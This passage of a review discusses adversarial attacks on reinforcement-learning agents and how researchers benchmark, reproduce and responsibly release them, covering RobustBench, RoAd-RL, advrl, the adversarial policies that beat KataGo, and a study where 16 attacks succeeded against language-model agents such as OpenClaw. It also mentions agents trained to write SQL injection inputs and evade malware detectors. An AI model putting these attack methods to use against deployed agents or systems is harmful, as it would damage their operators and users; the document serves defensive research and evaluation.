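| Hopper | 1,076 → 856 | 1,772 → 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 → 1,042 | 3,239 → 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 → 2,512 | 4,806 → 2,576 |
| Ant | 2,511 → −1,296 | 3,765 → 220 |

If these were the original agents, the attack alone caused the drops in score, which makes the drops better evidence than a comparison with retrained agents. They also show that the earlier scores were too high, even though Zhang's team had tried hundreds of attackers per agent and disclosed its search.

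The Atari agents are known exactly, because Sun's team downloaded the trained networks that Zhang's team and the Radial team had released. Sun's team also had to copy the other teams' environment settings, because the defended agents received one frame at a time instead of the usual four, and some had fewer available actions.

One Radial agent averaged 39,102 points in the game RoadRunner without an attack. At a budget of 3/255, the strongest older attack reduced its score to 9,808, and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366. Another Radial agent, trained with A3C, fell only from 30,854 to 29,768. In BankHeist, PA-AD had no effect on the average score of an agent trained with SA-Reg's method at a budget of 1/255. The agent's creators had proved that no perturbation of that size could change its action in more than 98% of the cases they checked, so PA-AD had few chances to change its action.

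Later papers sometimes leave the same uncertainty about which agents they tested. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), the WocaR-RL paper, says in its main text that the team reproduced the SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA results for comparison, which could mean attacking released agents or training new ones. A file name or checksum for each agent would settle the question.

Releasing the trained attackers also helps. Zhang's team did so in 2021, and *PA-AD*, a model collection from Sun's group at Furong Huang's lab at the University of Maryland, contains folders of victims and attackers for DQN, A2C and PPO. Finding a strong attacker may take hundreds of training runs, but a reader who has both networks can confirm the damage it does by loading them and running 50 episodes.

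## Shared libraries and benchmarks for attacks and defences

If every team ran the same tested attack code on the same public agents, a missing repository would matter much less. Ilahi and colleagues looked for such a standard in their survey of attacks on deep RL and judged the few existing benchmarks insufficient. Most of what they found was definitions of metrics. Adversarial regret, for example, is the return an agent collects without interference minus its return under attack. Time to failure is the number of consecutive observations an attacker must alter before the agent fails completely. Such definitions help teams report results in the same way, but they don't supply agents to attack or earlier scores to compare with.

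Researchers who study image classifiers have had both shared libraries and benchmarks since 2021, when *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, presented a public ranking of defences at NeurIPS.

### How RobustBench works

The benchmark measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever an attacker does within the budget. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. Nobody can calculate this share exactly for a large network, so Croce's team attacks the classifier and counts the images it still labels correctly. Like an agent's return under attack, the result is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes it too high.

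AutoAttack tests every defence with the same four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so two teams that run it on the same network should get almost the same result.

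Anyone who submits a defence must describe it in a public paper and give the trained weights to the maintainers, who run the attacks themselves. The weights can stay private, which may suit a company that won't publish them. The maintainers mark an entry without weights as unverified and may later remove it. By 2021 the ranking held more than 120 evaluations, and a public collection called the Model Zoo held more than 80 of the networks, each of which users can load with two lines of code. Croce and colleagues explain that even published weights had been awkward to combine, because each team used a slightly different network and its own way of rescaling the input.

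AutoAttack gave almost every defence a lower score than its inventors had published. One team had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, accounted for more than ten percentage points of that drop. This was suspicious because attacks that use gradients should normally do better. Croce's team therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks.

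The maintainers also exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for every image. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, and testers need a custom attack for each one. The exclusions make the scores more reliable, but they also keep any good defence of these kinds out of the ranking.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

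Public weights, fixed budgets and independent testing would all work for deep RL. The files would also need to include the observation normalisation and the environment version, a small addition to the weights.

An attack suite like AutoAttack is harder to build for deep RL. AutoAttack treats each image separately, whereas an attack on an agent can do little harm at any one step and still make a robot fall a second later. The strongest attacks on agents also need training and tuning for each defence. A deep RL benchmark would have to repeat that work for every entry or use a standard attack that misses some weaknesses.

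The rule against random behaviour would also need to change, because many policies sample their actions at random. Evaluators can usually turn off this sampling and use the average action, as long as they all do the same.

### The tools for deep RL

Ilahi and colleagues suggested combining general RL toolkits with separate attack code. One of their examples was rl-attack, which Behzadan and Munir released with a 2017 paper. It connects OpenAI Baselines, a set of RL algorithms, to CleverHans, a library of attacks on classifiers. This saved researchers from writing the attacks again, but it made the code depend on two other projects. The instructions specify version 2.0.0 of CleverHans, but the installation command doesn't include a version number, so it fetches the latest code.

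Four newer tools are more ambitious. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a large set of tasks with many kinds of disturbance. *Adaro-RL*, from the French research institute IRT SystemX, is a small library of simple attacks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library and a benchmark built with it. Andam and colleagues wrote the Advrl library while auditing earlier code.

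| Tool | Attacks | Defences | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | Random noise, an attacker based on a language model, altered physics, and an interface for other attackers | Its developers tested existing methods, including ATLA | Over 60, including robots, safety tasks and teams of agents |
| Adaro-RL (April 2026) | Three kinds of random noise and ten one-step gradient attacks | Training on attacked observations | Gymnasium tasks, each with a configuration file |
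| RoAd-RL (June 2026) | FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which alters only the most influential inputs | Seven filters that clean up observations | Gymnasium tasks; the benchmark uses a lunar lander and a motorway |
| Advrl (September 2026) | Random noise, maximal action difference, a critic attack, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD | SA-Reg, Radial, SA-ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL and Advis | Version 5 of the simulated robots |

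The most important difference between the four is which attacks they include. Every gradient attack in Adaro-RL and RoAd-RL works on one observation at a time. An undefended agent can withstand such attacks and still collapse under Robust Sarsa, as Zhang's Walker2d agent did, so a high score from either library is weak evidence of robustness. Only advrl includes the learned attacks that researchers use to test new defences.

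Robust-Gymnasium covers far more kinds of disturbance. It can alter the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment, at every step or only occasionally. In its featured attack, a language model is given a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and generates a false state for the agent. Gu and colleagues found that this harmed a PPO agent on Ant more than uniform random noise of the same size. Random noise is the weakest attack in common use, so this result is only weak evidence of the attack's strength. The attack may also be hard to repeat, because the result depends on the language model, which its provider can change or withdraw at any time.

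The breadth of Robust-Gymnasium can make comparisons harder to interpret. Gu's team tested ATLA, which trains agents against false observations, on tasks where a door handle or an object moved, and a method called RSC did better. This shows which method works better in a changed scene, but not which one better withstands an attacker who tampers with the sensors.

### What the libraries fix and leave open

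A shared library fixes the attack code, so everyone who runs PGD from RoAd-RL runs the same PGD. It also lets outsiders resolve contradictions in a paper. Andam and colleagues, for example, give two formulas for the gradient step in PA-AD, which should push the victim towards the adversary's chosen action, â:

main text: minimise ‖π(s̃) − â‖²

appendix: maximise ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖

The second formula doesn't contain â, so the adversary's choice would have no effect on the attack. It is probably a misprint, because the team's 432 PA-AD configurations did very different amounts of damage. Anyone can check in advrl's code which formula it uses.

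Users of a shared library still have to choose the attack settings. Advrl can train a Robust Sarsa critic with one command, but the user sets the learning rate in that command, and automatic tuning is planned but not yet available. Two teams could use the same library and both report "Robust Sarsa" results, but run attacks of very different strength.

Instructions can introduce mistakes too. Adaro-RL's main example applies an attack to HalfCheetah, a robot with continuous actions, although the same page lists that attack as being for discrete actions. The command-line version of the example sets ε to 0.01, while the supposedly equivalent Python version sets it to 0.1, so two people who copied different versions would report attacks that differ tenfold in size. The project's documentation site, IRT SystemX's *Guideline*, repeats the example with both problems.

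Even an identical ε can mean different things. Advrl limits the change to each observed value separately. RoAd-RL does this for agents with discrete actions, but for agents with continuous actions it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change:

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε

In the lunar lander task, the agent observes eight numbers. If ε = 0.05 limits the change to each number, an attacker can move all eight by 0.05. If ε limits the Euclidean norm of the whole change, an attacker who moves all eight equally can move each by only 0.05/√8, or about 0.018. When a paper gives ε without the norm, readers can't tell which of these limits applies, and here they differ by a factor of almost three.

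Users are also still responsible for environment versions. Gu's team used version 4 of some robots and version 5 of others in a single paper. Advrl uses version 5 throughout, so its users can't directly compare their scores with scores from version 4.

Advrl saves its seeds with the results of each attack, while RoAd-RL calculates the seed for each test episode from the experiment's seed s and the episode number ℓ:

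episode seed = (10,007 · s + ℓ) mod 2³¹

Experiment seeds 0, 1 and 2, with 40 episodes each, give 120 different seeds, and every attack and defence is tested from the same 120 starting situations. This makes comparisons fairer, because no defence gets an easier set of episodes.

None of the four projects lists a public collection of trained, defended agents among its main features. Adaro-RL's "zoo" contains configurations for training agents rather than trained ones. The lack of such a collection is the largest gap compared with RobustBench, whose Model Zoo lets a researcher try a new attack on dozens of defences in an afternoon. A deep RL researcher would have to train the defended agents first.

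It is too early to know whether anyone will maintain the 2026 libraries. The Python Package Index lists a single release of Adaro-RL, from April. Andam and colleagues promise to maintain advrl and add new methods as they appear, and Mohan and colleagues plan to add attacks that don't need gradients.

### Several "unified" tools

The developers of all four tools describe them as unified. Andam and colleagues call advrl, to the best of their knowledge, the first unified library of its kind, though Mohan's team had presented RoAd-RL as a unified library three months earlier. The claim is defensible if "its kind" means a library with both the leading training defences and the learned attacks, since RoAd-RL has neither. Mohan's team compares RoAd-RL with five earlier projects in a table where only RoAd-RL has a tick in every column. The columns include installation with a single command and support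 for Gymnasium, but not learned attacks.

The teams also seem to have worked without much knowledge of one another. Neither the RoAd-RL paper nor the advrl paper cites Robust-Gymnasium, and the advrl paper doesn't cite RoAd-RL. RobustRLlib, another library of defences, also appeared in 2026. Researchers who once had to combine several teams' code now have to choose between several libraries, and scores from different libraries can't be compared unless the attacks, budgets and environment versions match.

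### RoAd-RL's benchmark

Mohan and colleagues used their library to compare attacks and defences on six agents. They trained one agent with each of three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on each of two tasks, landing a spacecraft gently (LunarLander) and driving in traffic (Highway). They tested each agent under every pairing of four attack conditions (FGSM, PGD, JSMA and no attack) with eight defence conditions (seven filters and no defence), which gave 192 combinations. For each combination, they ran 600 episodes, 120 at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

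The score summarises all five budgets in one number. With J(ε) for the average return at budget ε and J₀ for the return without an attack or a defence, it is

score = (area under J(ε) from ε = 0 to 0.05) / (0.05 · J₀)

A score of 1 means that the attack and defence together made no difference on average. But the score can stay fairly high even if the return collapses at the largest budget. For example, if an agent's returns were 250, 250, 240, 200 and 50 at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, its score would be 0.71 with straight lines connecting the points. A real attacker would use the full budget and leave the agent with a fifth of its return. RoAd-RL can also calculate the worst results and CVaR, but the benchmark reports only this average.

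Some of the results appear below. The moving average replaces each observation with the mean of the last three. Rounding sets each value to one of 16 levels. Outlier clipping limits values that look unusual, and the detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one that looked normal.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
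| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| LunarLander PPO, PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several defences did more harm than the attacks. FGSM cut the DQN lander's score by about a fifth, but with the detector on, the score fell below zero, which means that the lander usually crashed. Its scores with the detector were almost the same under all three attacks (−2.018, −2.019 and −2.027), so the detector probably caused the crashes. A lander can't steer if it keeps receiving old observations. Results without an attack would settle the matter, but the published table shows only 126 of the 192 combinations, omitting the no-attack condition and one of the filters.

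Mohan and colleagues write in their abstract that the moving average "consistently achieves strong performance". It helped the SAC lander under PGD, but on Highway it nearly halved the SAC agent's score, even though the attacks had done no damage. The improvement for the DQN lander, from 0.793 to 0.805, is small enough to be chance, and the table gives no margin of error.

The researchers explain the PPO lander's scores above 1 by noting that this agent was close to a random baseline, so small perturbations sometimes improved its behaviour by luck. Dividing by a tiny J₀ then exaggerates every change. If the lander's average return with outlier clipping was −300, which is plausible for a spacecraft that crashes, its score of −16.4 would imply a J₀ of only about 18. A score of 1.428 would then mean a gain of about 8 points, on a task where the DQN agent averaged 273 at its best in training.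 A benchmark could avoid this by rejecting agents that haven't learned the task, or by printing J₀ beside every score.

The PPO agent on Highway scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 published combinations, including those with the filters that severely degraded the SAC agent's performance. This may be because it takes the same action whatever it observes. Since every combination uses the same episodes, such an agent would get the same return each time, and would be perfectly robust only because it ignores its observations.

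The benchmark uses only one trained agent per task and algorithm, so it can't measure how much the scores depend on chance in training. The three seeds vary only the test episodes. Another team that trained its own DQN lander with the same default settings might find that a different defence ranks first.

### Why ten steps did less damage than one

PGD normally does more damage than FGSM, but on the DQN lander it did less, leaving a score of 0.848 against FGSM's 0.793. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to push the observation into a region where the agent chooses a different action. That may explain why FGSM works well, but not why nine more steps would weaken the attack.

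The published settings suggest another possible cause, which the researchers don't discuss. RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 each. A value that moves in the same direction every time travels exactly ε and reaches the edge of the budget on the last step. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value turns back and never gets there. With u steps up and 10 − u steps down, it ends at

(2u − 10) · ε/10

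If PGD took seven steps up and three down, it would change the value by 0.4ε. At ε = 0.05, that is 0.02, while FGSM would change the value by the full 0.05.

The library can also start PGD from a random point, which normally strengthens the attack but could weaken it here. A value that starts at −0.5ε and moves up on all ten steps only reaches +0.5ε. If the starting points are spread evenly across the budget, half of the values start on the wrong side of zero and can't reach the far edge, even if the gradient never changes sign.

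Turning back can be correct, since PGD may have reached a local maximum of the loss. But the loss measures how strongly the observation pushes the agent away from its preferred action, not how much return the agent will lose, so the larger FGSM change could have a lower loss and still cause more crashes.

The same ten-step attack cut the SAC lander's score to 0.590, while FGSM left it at 0.967, which is evidence against giving the step size too much weight. But the SAC agent has continuous actions and a different perturbation limit, so the comparison doesn't rule out step size as the explanation for DQN. Chance is a third possibility, with one agent and 120 episodes per budget.

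A team could easily test whether the steps were too small by recording how far each value had moved after the tenth step, then repeating the attack with steps of ε/4 and letting the projection clip any value that went too far. If PGD then beat FGSM, the small steps were the problem. AutoAttack largely avoids this problem by adjusting its step size during the search. If Mohan and colleagues had reported only "PGD with ten steps", nobody outside the team would have had a reason to check the step size.

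### Defences tuned to the benchmark

Researchers can test every version of a new defence on a fixed benchmark and publish the one with the best score, which may just happen to stop the particular attacks in that benchmark. Gu and colleagues have a related worry about robust RL, where teams often evaluate a method in their own environment, which may suit it too well. Testing on sixty tasks makes it harder to favour a method in this way, but it doesn't help if the attacks are always the same, because a defence that exploits a flaw in PGD will exploit it on every task.

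RoAd-RL's filters show how an attack can miss a weakness. The attack code receives the observation and the policy, but not the defence. Unless the user builds the filter into the policy, the attacker plans as if the filter weren't there. With a moving average over three steps, the attacker's changes reach the agent as

(δₜ + δₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₂) / 3

If the changes to one value are +ε, −ε and +ε, the agent sees a shift of only ε/3. But an attacker who knows about the filter can choose +ε three times in a row, and the agent then sees the full ε, so the filter doesn't reduce the largest possible shift. It could still help by limiting how quickly the attacker can change direction, but the published improvement from 0.590 to 0.752 applies to an attacker who wasn't trying to get round the filter.

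An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Croce and colleagues accept adaptive attacks from anyone and especially encourage them for entries that trigger AutoAttack's warning. If an outside attack lowers a defence's score, the ranking shows the lower score in a separate column, which can expose a defence that was tuned to AutoAttack.

This only works if people submit attacks. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on submissions, and Croce's team observes that it received too few to stay up to date. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry as a minimum, so each gets at least one serious test. But an entry that nobody has attacked further looks the same as one that experts have tried and failed to break.

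Attacks can also overfit to the networks they are tested on, and before RobustBench, researchers tested most new attacks on the same two or three public networks. On one of these, the best attack led the second best by 0.03 percentage points, and such a small improvement is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on other networks. Deep RL has the same problem on a smaller scale, because many papers attack the agents that Zhang's team released.

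Inviting volunteers to submit adaptive attacks could work well for deep RL too, because checking a learned attacker is much easier than finding one. A volunteer could submit the attacker's weights, and the maintainers could run the attacker against the defended agent and confirm that no change exceeds ε. The maintainers would also need the defended agent's weights, so somebody would have to start collecting them.

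## How researchers release attack code responsibly

A public collection of trained attackers would make it easier to test defences, but also to misuse attacks. Researchers face the same trade-off on a smaller scale when they decide what to upload with a paper.

The main argument for release is that nobody can judge a defence without running strong attacks on it. Defenders also need attacks to train against. McFadden and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of 13 computers, where a perfect defender would score zero. A defender trained against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server scored −19 against that attacker. The same defender scored −104 against an unfamiliar attacker that tries to take over the whole network on the way to the server. A defender trained against this second attacker scored −61 against it.

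The argument against releasing attack code is that the code saves attackers work and researchers can't take it back. Rani and Rossow found that other users had copied 71% of the GitHub repositories in their sample of security artifacts, so deleting an original would often leave copies behind.

How much work a release saves an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues trained the attacking agents with PPO from Stable Baselines, a library anyone can install. Many attackers could do the same but have no copy of the victim agent to train against. Publishing a deployed agent's weights may therefore add more risk than publishing the attack code. However, the original weights are also what a second team most needs to check a result.

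### How the risk depends on the target

An attack on a simulated robot such as Walker2d endangers nobody, because the trained attacker exploits the behaviour of one particular network that people use only for research.

An attack on a public game program can affect real users, but it would do them little harm. Go players use KataGo, the program discussed below, to practise and to analyse their games. Someone with a working attack could embarrass its operators or win online games unfairly.

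A self-driving vehicle is a more serious case. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker usually can't edit a car's camera image, but other drivers and pedestrians can change what the car sees by how they move. They add that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing prevents new faults, but it also lets a successful attack keep working until the developer trains, validates and installs a replacement. An attacker can't practise millions of times on a public road, so training the attack would require a copy of the driving policy and a realistic simulator. Researchers would make the attack easier by publishing both, or by publishing an attacker they had already trained.

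An attacker could reach a network controller remotely and could easily try many times. Some deep RL agents for network security are attack tools. McFadden and colleagues released environments for training agents that write malicious inputs for websites, including SQL injection, which tricks a site into running an attacker's database commands. The agents train on deliberately vulnerable applications, but their inputs could also work on a real site with the same flaw. Another environment in the release carries less risk because its agent doesn't produce working malware. The agent learns to evade a malware detector by editing a report of what a malicious program did, not the program itself.

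### Full release for a simulated target

Gleave and colleagues had little reason to withhold anything, because their victims were simulated humanoids. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finishing line while a second robot tries to block it. A normal opponent won 47% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained attacker. The attacker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

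The team released its source code and videos. The victims' weights were already public, and the paper lists the attack's settings and the ranges the team searched. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores, so an outsider can train a new one against the same victim and see whether it wins as often. The paper doesn't say whether the team released its own attackers' weights, but they matter less than they would if training took months.

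An outsider can also test the explanation for the result. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner beat the same attacker 99% of the time, which shows that the attacker wins by influencing what the runner sees. The videos alone would show the falls, but not the win rate or the cause.

The code also lets people test a defence against a new attack instead of the old one. When Gleave's team retrained the runner against the attacker, the attacker's win rate dropped to about 10%. The team then trained a new attacker against the improved runner. The new attacker won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner up. A researcher with only the first attacker would have thought the defence worked.

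### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

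The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. KataGo's developers publish networks from its entire training history, which made this training possible and also lets other people check the attack.

The first version of the paper, which appeared in November 2022, described an attack that exploited the scoring rules. The attacker claimed one corner and scattered weak stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo, which was far ahead, passed before capturing them. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go, KataGo lost the territory where those stones remained. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tony Wang wrote in an online comment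 that the team was already working on attacks that didn't depend on such technicalities.

The team then modified KataGo so that it couldn't pass too early. The old attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained a new one. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this worked surprisingly well. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker beat the unmodified program in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and in 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. Human amateurs could still beat the attacker easily.

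Wang and colleagues released their code in a container with instructions, along with many game records. They also ran the attacker for a month on a public Go server, where anyone could play against it. Their list of released material doesn't include the attacker's weights. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics card, so few outsiders could repeat the training. But KataGo's main developer, David Wu, and other members of the computer Go community confirmed both weaknesses without needing to repeat the training. People also used the ring attack by hand against four other programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

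The team doesn't say in the main text whether it warned David Wu before the first version appeared, although it thanks him for advice on working with KataGo and reports having supplied game records for KataGo's training. From mid-December 2022, about a month after that version appeared, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way.

The next round of attack and defence is better documented. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked the retrained program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and found two new attackers that could beat it. David Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training in February 2024, about four months before the paper came out. This table shows how each version performed.

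| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, also trained on the two newer attacks | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

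In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The win rates aren't directly comparable, since more visits make KataGo harder to beat. Still, an attacker that wins more than half its games at 65,536 visits is exploiting a serious weakness.

Tseng and colleagues also built two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The last attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of its games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

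The second defence tested whether convolutional networks caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used these networks, which build up a picture of the board from small patches. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an online article about the attacks, had asked about this possibility. Tseng's team trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and ring attacks beat it too. As of June 2024, none of the three defences had withstood a newly trained attacker.

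### What the Go case says about warning developers first

Security researchers often tell a developer about a flaw privately, so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. This works well when a fix exists. By May 2024, David Wu had been training his Go program, KataGo, on ring positions for about 17 months, and it was still vulnerable. Delaying the original paper by three months would not have given him enough time to fix the flaw.

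Sharing the attack still helped, because the original attacker stopped winning and Wang's team needed another 1,155 graphics-card days to raise its win rate against the retrained program to 47%. A developer can make an attack require more computation without eliminating it. For a vehicle, the delay might give the manufacturer enough time to limit where the car drives or add a human supervisor, which would be a good reason to warn the manufacturer before releasing the attack.

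Outsiders can learn little from a statement that researchers warned a developer, unless the developer confirms the flaw, as David Wu did. That confirmation is useful evidence because the developer knows the system well and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

People can use the history of KataGo to argue for either secrecy or release. The program had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Someone who favours secrecy could say that the researchers created a threat that didn't exist. Someone who favours release could reply that thousands of users hadn't noticed the flaw and would have gone on trusting the program. The argument for release seems stronger here because the harm from publication was some lost games of Go. It would be weaker if the same flaw were in a fleet of cars that nobody could repair.

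### Holding part of the attack back

Researchers can publish examples of a successful attack, such as Go game records, without releasing the program that produced them. Anyone can load a position from these records into KataGo and see that it misjudges the ring of stones. But a record of a won game doesn't show how many games the attacker lost, so an outsider can confirm the weakness but not the 97% win rate.

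Published examples may also give away the attack. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the game records and learned to play the ring strategy without computer help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it had learned to beat KataGo specifically. In this case, the strategy was more dangerous to other programs than the attacker's weights, so withholding the code while publishing the records would have protected very little.

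This probably wouldn't apply to an attack on Walker2d's observations, because a person could learn almost nothing about how to attack another robot from 17 slightly altered numbers per time step.

Another compromise is to share material on request. Wang's team put many game records online and offered more to researchers who asked. Requests let authors find out who wants the material and why, but other researchers can then check the results only if the authors are willing to answer. Raff, for example, got no reply for nearly half the papers he asked about. The month-long public server avoided this problem because people could test the attacker without asking for a copy. They could confirm that the attacker beat strong programs and lost to novices, but only while the server was running.

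Some researchers wait until a conference accepts their paper before they release attack code. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) promised to do this with their attack test cases in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They studied agents built on language models, which read messages and use software tools, rather than policies trained by trial and error. The team tried 16 attacks on four such agents. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, the most popular, and seven worked against IronClaw, which its developers designed with security in mind.

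Pirch and colleagues judge that the benefits of releasing the test cases outweigh the risk of misuse, because other people had already documented these kinds of attack, the paper also proposes defences, and developers can use the tests to check their own agents. The first reason is only partly convincing, since knowing that a type of attack exists is different from knowing that it works on a particular version of a product. The researchers seem to have recognised this, because they reported their specific findings to all four developers even though the general methods were public.

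Delaying the code until acceptance probably does little to stop attackers in this case. The paper already describes each attack in a few steps and names the versions tested, and many of the attacks consist of asking the agent to do something it shouldn't. The delay may matter more to people who want to check the results. The team counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success is

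1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

so someone who tried it once would usually fail, even though the reported result was correct. The choice of language model matters too. With GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without changes to the instructions. The test cases would settle such details, provided that the team releases them as promised.

### Checking a defence without an attack

A second team can check some defences without attack code. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that the return can't fall below a certain level, whatever an attacker does within the budget. Running an attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

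Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, a different group from the KataGo team, train agents to obtain better certificates and have put their code in a public repository. Their method, CAMP, builds on policy smoothing, which adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The tester runs the noisy agent m times and counts how often it reaches some target return. To allow for luck, the tester subtracts

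√( ln(2/α) / (2m) )

from that share, where 1 − α is the desired level of confidence. Call the result P. If an attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total Euclidean length of at most τ, the chance of reaching the target under attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose an agent reaches the target in 943 of 1,000 runs. Subtracting the correction for 95% confidence, 0.043, gives a P of 0.90. If τ equals σ, the agent will reach the target at least 61% of the time under any attack within the budget. If τ is twice σ, the guarantee falls to about 24%. Repeating the calculation for many targets gives a lower bound on the average return.

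The CAMP paper reports certified returns up to twice those of earlier methods. With the repository, a reviewer can train one agent with CAMP and another with an earlier method, run both under noise and compare the bounds. Without it, a reviewer who has the return from every run, σ and τ can still recalculate the published bound.

The guarantee applies only to the agent with noise added, which usually performs worse than the same agent without it, and CAMP handles only agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. The budget τ covers the entire episode, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over 400 steps can use only τ/20 at each one. A certificate for τ = 1 is therefore much weaker than it may seem to readers used to a per-step ε. The certificate also doesn't cover a hostile opponent like the one in Go, who wins with legal moves.

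Attack code is still useful for checking the certificate. If an attack stays within the budget and pushes the average return clearly below the bound, the proof or the code must contain a mistake.

### Written ethics statements

Many authors now explain in their papers why they consider publication acceptable. In their paper on ACoE, Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that studying robustness unavoidably produces knowledge of how to break older policies, which may give "some tools to bad actors". They argue that the paper also provides tools to reduce the harm, and that the benefits far outweigh it.

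The statement is reasonable for a defence that the team tested in simulators and Atari games, but it contains nothing readers can verify. For that they need the separate reproducibility statement, which lists the code for the defence, step-by-step descriptions, settings and proofs, but not the trained attackers. The team reports that it trained each attacker for 500 episodes and that its best agent kept a return of 4,931 on Walker2d under the PA-AD attack. An outsider can train the defence and attack it again, but can't tell from the listed material whether the original attackers had finished learning.

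McFadden and colleagues considered whether their review might point attackers to weaknesses in security systems that use deep RL. They concluded that earlier papers had already revealed those weaknesses and that better research would help defenders more. They withheld their judgements of individual papers to keep the criticism constructive, so anyone who doubts the totals must review all 66 papers again.

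### Risks to people who run the code

Released code can also endanger the people who download it. Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences with automatic tools, which produced 132,431 warnings. The most widespread type, found in 611 artifacts (44%), was for loading data in a way that can execute hidden commands.

Deep RL researchers should take this type seriously because it can affect checkpoints. Python's pickle format can run code when someone opens a file, and PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, uses pickle in its loading function, so a stranger's checkpoint may contain code as well as weights. In one artifact that Rani and Rossow examined, a program opened a saved file before checking whether it was the right one, so any hidden code would have run before the check.

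The researchers reviewed 250 of the 132,431 warnings by hand, choosing five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types. Of these, 138 were false alarms. Another 102 were unsafe habits with no apparent way for an attacker to exploit them in the artifact's current use. Only 10, or 4%, posed a plausible risk if someone reused the code in a realistic setting. That percentage isn't an estimate for all the warnings, because the sample gave every type equal weight and left out the rarer ones.

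Rani and Rossow also built an AI agent to sort the warnings. With Claude Sonnet 5, it separated security problems from false alarms with 94% accuracy, but it identified only four of the ten plausible risks. With GPT-5.6, it identified nine, but 40% of the warnings it labelled as plausible risks were mislabelled. The Claude version would cost about 23 cents per warning, or roughly $22 for an average artifact.

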